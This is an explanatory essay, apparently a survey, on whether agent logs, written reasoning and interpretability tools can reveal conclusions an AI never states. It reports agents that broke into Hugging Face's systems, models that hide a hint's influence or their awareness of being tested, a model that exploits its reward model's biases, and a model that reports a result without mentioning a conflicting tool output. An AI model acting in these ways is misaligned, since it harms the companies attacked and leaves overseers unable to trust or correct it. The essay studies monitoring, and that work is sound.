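The high figure for Gemma is less reassuring than it seems, because a model that mentions a hint in only 10% of responses has an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent responses. An auditor investigating a deletion has only the response that led to it.

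Their other result matters more for latent conclusions. They used mediation analysis, treating the written reasoning as the intermediate step, and found that some of a hint's effect on the answer passed through text that never mentioned the hint. The hint changed what the model wrote, and that text led to a different answer. Written reasoning can help cause a decision while leaving out what shaped it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests asking why a model would mention anything, given that training rewards it mainly for being right.

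Some omissions occur without any planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes argue for "yes" both times. It also describes models that make an error in their working and then correct it without saying so. These corrections are closer to a latent conclusion, because an unwritten result seems to have shaped the later steps, although the model may have just remembered the final answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases in which the reasoning gave no false cause, but a reader still could not have predicted the action from it, as with the database agent's log.

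### Answers that are readable before the model writes them

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the inference itself by predicting a model's final multiple-choice answer at points along its written reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with three methods. The first used a probe to read the model's hidden states. The second, a forced answer, interrupted the reasoning and made the model choose immediately. The third used a monitor, another language model that read the text so far and could reply that the text did not yet indicate an answer.

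On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were far more accurate than the monitor from the start. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had given R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before R1 wrote any of this, and the reasoning did not change it.

The gap was smaller on GPQA, which has harder questions than MMLU. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A difference of 0 means the hidden states and the text gained information at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

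A probe may be able to read R1's answer before R1 has settled on it. R1 can answer most MMLU questions without reasoning, so its first guess will usually match its final answer even if it uses the reasoning to check that guess. R1 also expressed second thoughts less than half as often per step when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, which suggests that the doubts it wrote often reflected real uncertainty.

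*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard. A model sees part of a written computation and gives an answer, and it counts as committed only from the point after which every such answer is correct. Halfway through the reasoning, no combination of models had reached that point in more than 19% of cases, and at 80% of the way through, the highest share was 44%. The sample included reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, so these figures understate how often a model had settled on an answer, right or wrong.

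There is some experimental evidence that the early signal helps cause the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction for the answer's token from hidden states at four depths. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter model on one logic task, and in up to 23% for a smaller model on mathematics. The largest effect in the 32-billion-parameter model came in late layers, where removing that direction nearly amounts to stopping the model from writing the token, so this result is weaker evidence of an earlier belief.

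These models also eventually write their answers, whereas the database agent never writes its premise. The experiments therefore show that a model can work out an answer before writing it, but not how often a model reaches a conclusion that it never writes.

After a model settles on an answer, the rest of its reasoning may make little difference to that answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three open-weight models after each sentence and forced an answer. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence at which the model's confidence in that answer rises most. In mathematics problems solved by gpt-oss-20b, that rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary often came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning for a Gemma model and 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers excluded questions that the model could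 answer correctly without reasoning, so the pattern isn't limited to easy recall.

They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary instead, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. Later steps therefore had some influence, at least when badly corrupted. The comparison is uneven, though, because the model could still use the intact early reasoning when only later numbers were altered. The pivotal sentence may also state the answer openly, in which case the conclusion is not latent.

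In the later steps, the model often wrote sentences that seemed to recheck its work. If agents behave similarly, a line such as "let me make sure this database is safe to delete" is weak evidence that the agent actually checked. A query to the inventory is better evidence because it can return a fact the agent didn't have when it decided.

### Changing the record

Researchers can also alter what an agent has written and see whether it acts differently. In Khanzadeh's *Project Ariadne* (2026), an agent built on GPT-4o answers a question, and a second model rewrites the first step of its reasoning to contradict the original. The agent continues from the altered step, and a judge compares the two final answers. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general knowledge cases and 96% of scientific ones, but only 20% of mathematical ones. In one case, the altered step denied that humans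 are changing the climate, and the agent still reached its original conclusion.

The exact rates deserve little weight. The paper mentions both 500 queries and an audit of 30 pieces of reasoning, and 92% and 96% can't both come from separate groups within a total of 30. The agent also generated its later steps anew and, as Khanzadeh notes, often spotted the contradiction and returned to its usual view. If it did so in writing, the record shows why the answer survived. Otherwise, the answer most likely survived because of a fact stored in the model's weights. That fact is outside the written record, but it isn't a conclusion the agent reached during the run.

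Actions can also follow the record closely. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) had models read a structured record of an event and choose one of six actions, such as option A, veto or defer. Jia then changed the field that should decide the action and checked whether the choice changed with it. Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time with the field present and 3.7% without it. When the field came from a different event, GPT-5.4 mini still followed it in 96% of cases and Qwen3-Max in 53%.

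Jia's results probably differ from Khanzadeh's because the tasks differ. GPT-4o already knew the facts about climate change, while Jia's models had no other source for the right action. In the tests with the misplaced field, the field also contained the code for an action, so following it was close to obeying an instruction. Jia makes no claim about hidden mechanisms. The measure does seem useful for less artificial work. Across 300 software issues, adding it to other predictors of whether a model would find the right file raised their AUC (the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure) from 0.873 to 0.935.

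An engineer could try this on the database agent by changing "the disk is 94% full" to "the disk is 41% full" in its written reasoning just before the deletion. If the agent still deletes the database, that sentence did not control the action. The cause might be a latent conclusion, a habit, a strict instruction or the original disk reading, which is still in the agent's input. To narrow these down, the engineer would have to change the reading as well, and then compare runs with different host names.

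### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

A supervisor may not need a full account of a decision if the written reasoning contains enough to reveal a problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that they could not solve, along with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, and others had to be worked out. One was an email containing a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta, which the model had to solve before adding 4 to the result.

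METR first measured which clues each model could work out without writing anything. In 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the hint test's, because a model that writes out the calculation passes even if it gives a false source for the numbers, such as a dream.

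METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the model's output, but not the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. Detection stayed at about 99% when the clue was trivial and the model often failed to mention it. When a model gets the right answer to a problem it can't solve on its own, its argument is probably missing a step, and a reader can notice that without knowing the clue. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that it may also have made them mention the clues more often.

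Later models show a similar difference between easy and hard hints. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), tested 11 models from six families on questions they could usually answer. The paper measured how often each model followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning it, minus how often it chose that answer without the hint. This difference ranged from 3 percentage points (gpt-oss-120b) to 38 (GPT-5.5) with simple hints, but was at most 5 points with hints that required a calculation. Models might also ignore harder hints because decoding them takes effort, so the drop doesn't show that they would be open about what influenced them on every hard task.

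A model's need to write only partly explains what it discloses. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could decode some multiplication hints without writing. But in a further experiment, models that had not been told to hide their use of the hint concealed it less than 30% of the time in every combination of model and task. Dhoot suspects that training encourages this openness, and warns that it could disappear if developers optimised models against monitors.

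The database case is harder than METR's because the agent could reach its premise without writing out its reasoning, and the argument in its log has no obvious gap.

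## What do an agent's logs record, and what do they miss?

The database agent's written reasoning has no obvious gap, so an engineer investigating the deletion would turn to the rest of the log. A typical agent log lists events in order, and the software around the model writes most of it automatically. After an incident, an engineer can use each kind of entry to answer a different question.

| Entry | Question it can answer |
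|---|---|
| Instructions and prompts | What did people ask for, and which rules did the agent have? |
| Tool calls | What did the agent do, to which system and in what order? |
| Tool results | What information did the agent have when it acted? |
| Outputs | What did it tell the user, and was that true? |
| Memory writes and summaries | What did it pass on to later steps, sessions or agents? |
| Permissions and approvals | Could it act alone, and did anyone agree to the action? |
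| Written reasoning, in full or as a summary | Which reasons did it state? |

Only the last row is about why the agent acted. A company that rents its model may get only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the hint tests showed that even the full text can omit what influenced the model.

### The database log, line by line

For the invented deletion, a complete log might look like this:

| | Type | Content |
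|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Keep disk usage below 80%. |
| 2 | Tool call | Show disk usage and list databases. |
| 3 | Tool result | Disk 94% full (940 of 1,000 GB). Largest database: 330 GB, on host orders-test-02. |
| 4 | Written reasoning | The disk is 94% full. This database is the largest item on it. Removing it will bring usage below the limit. |
| 5 | Tool call | Delete the database on orders-test-02. |
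| 6 | Tool result | Deleted. Disk 61% full. |
| 7 | Output | Disk usage is now 61%. |

These seven lines record every event, and an engineer could reconstruct the whole deletion from them. But they don't record the premise "this database is a disposable test copy", which belongs somewhere between lines 3 and 5.

The log also doesn't show which evidence led to the decision. The host name appears in line 3 and again in line 5, so the agent clearly used it as an address. But we can't tell whether the name was also a reason for the deletion, because an agent that chose the database purely for its size would have left the same seven lines.

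The engineer could find out by replaying the run with a different host name. This requires the exact text the model received, including the standing instructions and tool descriptions that many logs leave out. It also requires the same model version, the same sampling settings, and a copy of the systems as they were before the deletion.

Storing the hidden states during the run would avoid some of this trouble, but they take up far more space than the text. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for a run of a million tokens, whose text would fit in a few megabytes. Keeping the exact text and recomputing the states when someone needs them takes far less storage, but it works only as long as the investigator can still run the model.

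### Nine kinds of link

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do and why. It represents a run as a graph whose nodes are either pieces of content, such as documents and claims, or events, such as tool calls. Nine kinds of link can connect these nodes, and they fall into four families that require different evidence.

| Family | Links | How to establish one |
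|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Use, generate, update | Software can usually log it as it happens |
| Content | Derive | Check whether one piece of content is a transformed version of the other |
| Cause | Trigger, depend on | Change or remove the earlier item, rerun, and see whether the later step changes |
| Support | Support, contradict, invalidate | Read both items and judge; "invalidate" also takes authority and timing into account |

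Software can sometimes log the trigger for a step directly, for example when it starts the step automatically in response to an event. But no log, however detailed, can show directly that a particular decision depended on a particular piece of evidence.

Wang and colleagues also classify links by source. The agent's software records some links, a person or model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares others itself, such as when it attaches a citation to a claim. Declared links are the weakest. Wang and colleagues count written reasoning among them, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

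They therefore advise anyone building an auditable agent to keep logging at the level of steps and to spend the money on tools for replaying runs and a consistent procedure for judging whether evidence supports a claim. This seems right for the database agent. Splitting line 4 into 30 separately timed tokens would reveal nothing about test copies, while replays with other host names might show that the name mattered.

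However, replaying a decision takes many reruns, because each earlier entry has to be tested separately and results vary by chance. With 40 earlier entries and 100 reruns for each, a single decision would take 4,000 reruns, so a company would probably reserve replays for its most damaging accidents.

Even then, the graph would link the host name straight to the deletion. Wang and colleagues allow for intermediate claims, but if the agent never states a claim, there is nothing to enter. The graph can still show that a justification is missing. Software could flag every deletion that has no recorded evidence that the data is disposable, including the one on line 5. Someone has to decide in advance that deletions need such evidence, which is one reason to have agents record their claims by type.

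There is little evidence of how well any system does this. Wang and colleagues catalogued benchmarks in 25 entries, and none evaluates the whole chain from evidence, tools and memory to safety and recovery. Even when they scored each family of benchmarks by its best member, no family had strong coverage of the links between items or of recovery from errors. The finding applies only to works they reached by following citations from 15 starting points, and they scored the benchmarks without an independent second coder.

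One proposed measure is trace completeness, the share of what happened that the log records. It is hard to measure because the missing part is unrecorded. The proposed method is to run agents in a test system that records everything, then compare an ordinary log with that record. This would reveal a missing tool call, but not a claim that the agent never wrote, because the test system could not record it either.

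### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside researchers published their findings on the same day in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside investigators had far better records than most companies would have after an accident, so the case suggests which questions even good logs leave unanswered.

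METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

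The investigators' first records were much less complete. After two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they sampled messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. OpenAI repeated this check on a larger scale and concluded that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, in which the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. They estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel.

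This check was possible because the messages and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. A missing transcript shows up as messages with no known writer, but no second record would show that an agent left a conclusion unstated.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators took some action times from command outputs that included a timestamp and estimated the rest. They checked this method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. METR found at least 96 transcripts containing some false tool results, all of them small in scale and easy to spot. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of tracing systems, and none established that the record was protected against later changes.

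More fundamentally, the investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype not intended for release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. There are obvious security reasons for this, but it meant the investigators could not rerun a decision with one fact changed to see whether the model chose differently.

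The raw reasoning was still very useful, because it recorded beliefs that the investigators could find and compare with the facts. Many agents believed that the program scoring their test would check how they had reached an answer. METR traced this belief to the agents' reading of a paper about the test, and understands that OpenAI had not set up the check.

The agents also seemed to assume that the scoring program would not look at their written reasoning. METR isn't sure why, and suggests that they may have picked this up in training, from the paper or from general knowledge of how such programs work. If the idea came from the paper, agents that had never read it should be less likely to hold it. That would have been fairly simple to test with a working copy of the model.

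Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One of these agents missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. METR also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators' picture of the incident therefore depended partly on another model's unstated judgments about what was important or harmless.

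### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, and who verified the result. Other articles require companies to keep such logs for at least six months.

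The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 12. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 12 requires a record of events, which the seven-line log provides. It doesn't require the reasons behind those events, let alone reasons the system never stated. The database agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway, since routine storage maintenance isn't among the listed uses. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions about them. A company could base that explanation on the model's written reasoning and so repeat its omissions.

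The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models. Signatories agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The first report is due within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Reports should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them.

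An unstated conclusion could be a root cause. But developers who have a duty to analyse causes can only use the evidence that survives, and the code doesn't specifically require them to save hidden states or keep a model available for replays. A developer could report in good faith that the agent followed its disk space rules too aggressively, even if an unstated conclusion was the cause.

### Can accountability do without reasons?

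In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that AI should not be made more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They open with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at other developers.

Criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, according to an overview in Just Security. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. If no human did, the agent's written reasoning may be the closest thing to evidence of purpose. An agent that guessed wrongly about the database and one that meant to harm the company could leave identical logs, though the company would want to respond to them very differently.

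However, the evidence from written reasoning may not last. Taylor and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight, including incident investigation, are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. They recommend that developers track and report such changes.

The opposing view is that a company can control what its agents do without knowing why they do it. Wang and colleagues describe two old principles of computer security that carry over to agents: give each program only the access it needs, and check every sensitive action when it happens. They cover AgentBound, which limits the resources an agent's tool servers can reach, and AgentSpec, which enforces rules that users write. The company could have barred its maintenance agent from deleting databases, or made every deletion reversible for 30 days. Either measure could have saved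 the orders, whatever the agent had concluded about the host name.

Courts could likewise concentrate on outcomes. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies responsible for how their systems behave. If a rule made a company pay for certain kinds of damage regardless of the agent's reasons, a court would mainly need to know what happened, which ordinary logs record well.

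The opposing view is more convincing in the database case. Access limits and recoverable deletions work whether or not the agent states its premise, while someone reading the agent's three true sentences would probably have allowed the deletion. A company that can afford only one kind of protection should start with access limits and recoverable deletions.

These controls also have gaps. Some agents need the power to delete things, and a 30-day recovery period helps only if somebody notices the loss within 30 days. A recovery period also can't undo the leak of a password. Tools that track where information comes from would probably have allowed the deletion too, because the host name came from the company's own systems and the agent misread it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing the source of a value may miss this kind of error.

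Outcomes are an even weaker guide to an agent's reasoning when each decision looks acceptable by itself. Suppose a bank's agent refuses a loan. It has permission to do so, and the bank can reverse the decision. The log would look the same whether the agent based the refusal on the applicant's income or on an unstated guess about their ethnicity, drawn from their surname. Statistics on thousands of refusals might reveal a pattern, but an applicant who asks why they were refused has only the record of one case.

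## Can a monitor find a conclusion that was never written?

The bank's log can't show whether its agent guessed an applicant's ethnicity, but the model's hidden states might. Methods for reading those states produce anything from a single score to whole sentences. Researchers can instead run the agent forward to see what it is about to do.

### Probes, lenses and features

A linear probe takes one hidden state *h*, from a chosen layer and token, and returns a score between 0 and 1:

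score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

An engineer finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* by training the probe on hidden states with known labels. A quicker method is to set *w* to the average hidden state on one kind of prompt minus the average on the opposite kind. With either method, the probe detects only the distinction its builder chose.

Labels for training the probe are hard to get. To detect the conclusion "this database is a disposable test copy", the engineer needs examples of agents that reached it and agents that didn't. Labelling the databases is easy, but a probe trained on those labels learns to predict facts about databases, not what the agent has concluded about them. The two differ in the runs that matter, where the agent is wrong about the database.

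The logit lens needs no labels or training. A model normally multiplies only the final layer's hidden state by a matrix to get scores for the next token. The lens does the same with a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If "disposable" appears on the list before the agent has written it, that is a useful clue. But a list of single tokens doesn't show which of several databases the word refers to, or whether the model accepted or rejected the idea.

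Sparse autoencoders, which supplied most of the directions in the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiments, also learn without labels. They rebuild each hidden state as a sum of features, each a direction *d* with a strength *f*:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Most of the strengths *f* are zero, and the output is a list of the features with nonzero strengths. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it most. As with the lens, the features for "database" and "test copy" can both be active even if the model hasn't combined them into a claim.

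Feng, Russell and Steinhardt introduced propositional probes in 2024 to recover whole claims. Some of the probes detect people and attributes, and a further calculation compares hidden states to find which attribute the model has linked to which person. From a text about Greg the nurse and Laura the physicist, the method recovers "Greg works as a nurse" instead of a list of names and jobs. The recovered statements stayed accurate in tests where a planted instruction or a bias made the model answer wrongly. However, the method covers only a few fixed categories and was designed for facts stated in the input. Nobody has shown that it can recover an inference such as "disposable".

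### Turning hidden states into sentences

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer free-form questions about hidden states. An activation oracle is a copy of the model with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, software adds the hidden state under investigation, *v*, to the placeholder's own state *p*, at matching length:

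*p*′ = *p* + |*p*| *v* / |*v*|

The oracle then writes its answer. It learned to do this from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a hidden system prompt and predictions of the text just before or after a token. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. On models that silently follow an encoded instruction, the margin was smaller, at 59% to 52%.

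A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's hidden states in text without needing a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns a hidden state into a short text, and a second copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a hidden state. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstructed state match the original. After training, the pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the hidden states.

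One of their cases closely resembles a latent conclusion. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a graph of the features that influenced the answer supported this.

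### Invented content

NLA texts often make false claims about what the model has read. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the text quoted a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that appeared nowhere in the input. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the input, because they had no text to check claims about the model's conclusions against.

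A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a human reader will understand the verbaliser's text correctly. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the score stays the same if the verbaliser consistently changes what its words mean and the reconstructor reverses the change. If the pair swapped the meanings of "live" and "disposable", the score wouldn't change, but a human reader would draw the opposite conclusion.

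Denamganaï also tested whether the texts help a reader tell a true account from a false one. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote one true account and several false ones with one or two claims changed. Another model then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. It scored 12% with NLA texts about Qwen2.5-7B, about 25% with texts about Gemma-3-12B, and 92 to 100% with the conversation itself, where 0% means no better than with shuffled evidence and 100% means perfect. NLA texts were much more useful for identifying which conversation a hidden state came from. In the database case, such a text might show that the agent was thinking about test systems, but not whether it took the database for a test copy or for live data on a test machine.

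One of Denamganaï's questions was whether a hint had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the conversation. A linear probe found this information in the hidden states, but the hint never appeared in the NLA texts. Activation oracles and the logit lens did little better. Both models are small, and NLAs for larger ones may work better. The result is still discouraging, because an auditor most needs such a tool to show what caused an answer.

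A tool may also reconstruct the nearby text from the hidden state and answer from that text, as any reader of the log could. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence that this doesn't always happen. Given the same text, models hiding different secret words produced different NLA readings, so the readings must have drawn on something besides the text. A related problem with oracles is that the question can suggest an answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to prevent this by having one model turn the hidden state into text before anyone asks a question, and a second model answer from that text alone.

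### Unstated test awareness

Researchers have used many of these tools to look for the conclusion "this is a test", partly because counting written mentions of it has become misleading. According to AISI figures cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

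Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if the NLA text for any of them showed awareness of a test. By this measure, the model was test-aware in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of ordinary conversations. In the destructive coding runs, it never wrote that it suspected a test. In a blackmail test, one NLA text read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

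The percentages mean little on their own. If the method wrongly flagged 1 token in 1,000, checking 50 tokens per transcript and counting any flag as awareness would flag about 5% of transcripts that contain none. The method can also miss awareness that appears in only part of a transcript. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had openly written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare one set of transcripts with another.

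An auditor investigating an accident has to judge a single run. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether monitoring tools can do this. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its reply whenever it recognised a test, and to write nothing about tests in its reasoning. The sign marks the runs in which the model recognised a test, a label that probes normally lack. They then applied ten linear probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian lens (a logit lens that estimates the effect of the layers it skips) and activation oracles to hidden states from before the sign appeared. None of these tools consistently beat chance at detecting whether the model had recognised a test. All of them had been built on the original model, so none could have learned what the sign meant.

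The sign may not exactly track a belief about being tested. When the system prompt reminded the model of its rule, the sign appeared on 99.7% of MMLU exam questions but only 5% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. When the prompt also stated that this was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The model seems to have responded mainly to how exam questions look. The extra training may also have changed its hidden states in ways that tools built on the original model couldn't detect. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because NLAs were not among the methods tested, but it is a reason not to treat any of these readings as proof of what a model believed in a particular run.

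### Knowing what to look for

Researchers knew to look for test awareness, but nobody was looking for the conclusion "this database is a disposable test copy". A company that had thought of it could have required an inventory check before every deletion, which is cheaper and more reliable than a probe. Probes are more useful for conclusions that people can name but can't easily block with a rule, such as the bank agent's guess about ethnicity.

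Finding an unexpected conclusion requires a tool that doesn't start from a question. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA texts mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had decided that the user's real language was Russian. These texts led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers doubt anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the right question.

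Finding an unstated motive is still unreliable. Anthropic had an AI auditor investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the known biases of the system that scored it. When the auditor couldn't search the training data, it found the underlying motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% with other tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

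### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose that 1 step in 1,000 rests on a dangerous latent conclusion, and that a detector catches 90% of these steps and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 steps, it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

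In general, if a share *p* of steps is dangerous, and the detector flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then

share of alarms that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

On a test set in which half the steps are dangerous, the same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms, which hides the problem. In real use, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% for even half of its alarms to be right.

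Checking fewer steps is an easier way to raise the share of alarms that are right. If the company runs the detector only on commands that delete data, and 1 in 20 of those commands rests on a bad conclusion, 83% of alarms are right. Adding a second detector of the same quality would raise the original 8% to 89%, but only if the two made their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both read the same hidden states.

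The time it takes to check each alarm also matters. Checking 1,089 alarms takes about three hours of machine time if each triggers a ten-second inventory query, but 272 hours if a person spends 15 minutes on each.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) shows how an oracle can trade coverage for reliability. On the secret-word task, its single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. The oracle therefore gave a correct answer in about 18% of all cases and no answer in about 81%. That may suit an investigator looking for leads, but a monitor with the same coverage would let most dangerous steps through.

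### Models that reason in vectors

In some experimental models, every intermediate conclusion is unwritten. Coconut takes its last hidden state as its next input instead of writing a word and reading it back, so each reasoning step is a vector. CODI does the same after passing the vector through a small extra network. Both learn from written solutions. Coconut's training gradually replaces the written steps with vectors, while CODI learns to match the hidden states of a version that writes its steps out. The model writes its answer after a fixed number of vectors, often six.

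Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, used the logit lens to look for arithmetic steps in these vectors. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top token was 30 for one of Coconut's vectors, 40 for a later one and 70, the answer, for the last. Counting numbers from the question as available inputs, they found a complete correct solution in 65 to 93% of the problems answered correctly and 24 to 36% of those answered wrongly, across the models. As a control, they looked for five solutions to unrelated problems, and found at least one in 2 to 8% of cases.

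A step that a monitor can read may still have no effect on the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut and CODI with a control model that had fixed "pause" tokens in place of vectors. On graph path-finding puzzles, the control showed the same pattern that earlier researchers had taken as evidence that Coconut explores several paths at once. In arithmetic, intermediate results could be read from the control more often than from CODI. Aswal and colleagues then removed the vectors or pause tokens and measured accuracy.

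| Model | Graph puzzles | With steps removed | Arithmetic | With steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control with pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with its training stages partly mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut needed its vectors for arithmetic but not for the graph puzzles, so an auditor who read a "search" in the puzzle vectors would have learned nothing about how the model reached its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that the models rarely needed the vectors on logic puzzles, which is why the two researchers decoded steps only from arithmetic.

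Reading the steps in order can mislead too. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one vector at a time to zero and found that some mattered much more than others. Early vectors often influenced late ones directly, whereas in written reasoning each step mostly influenced the next.

The arithmetic results are encouraging for monitoring such models, but they come from models with at most a few billion parameters, trained to compress human-readable solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learned to reason in vectors without training on worked solutions might be much harder to decode.

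### Running the agent forward

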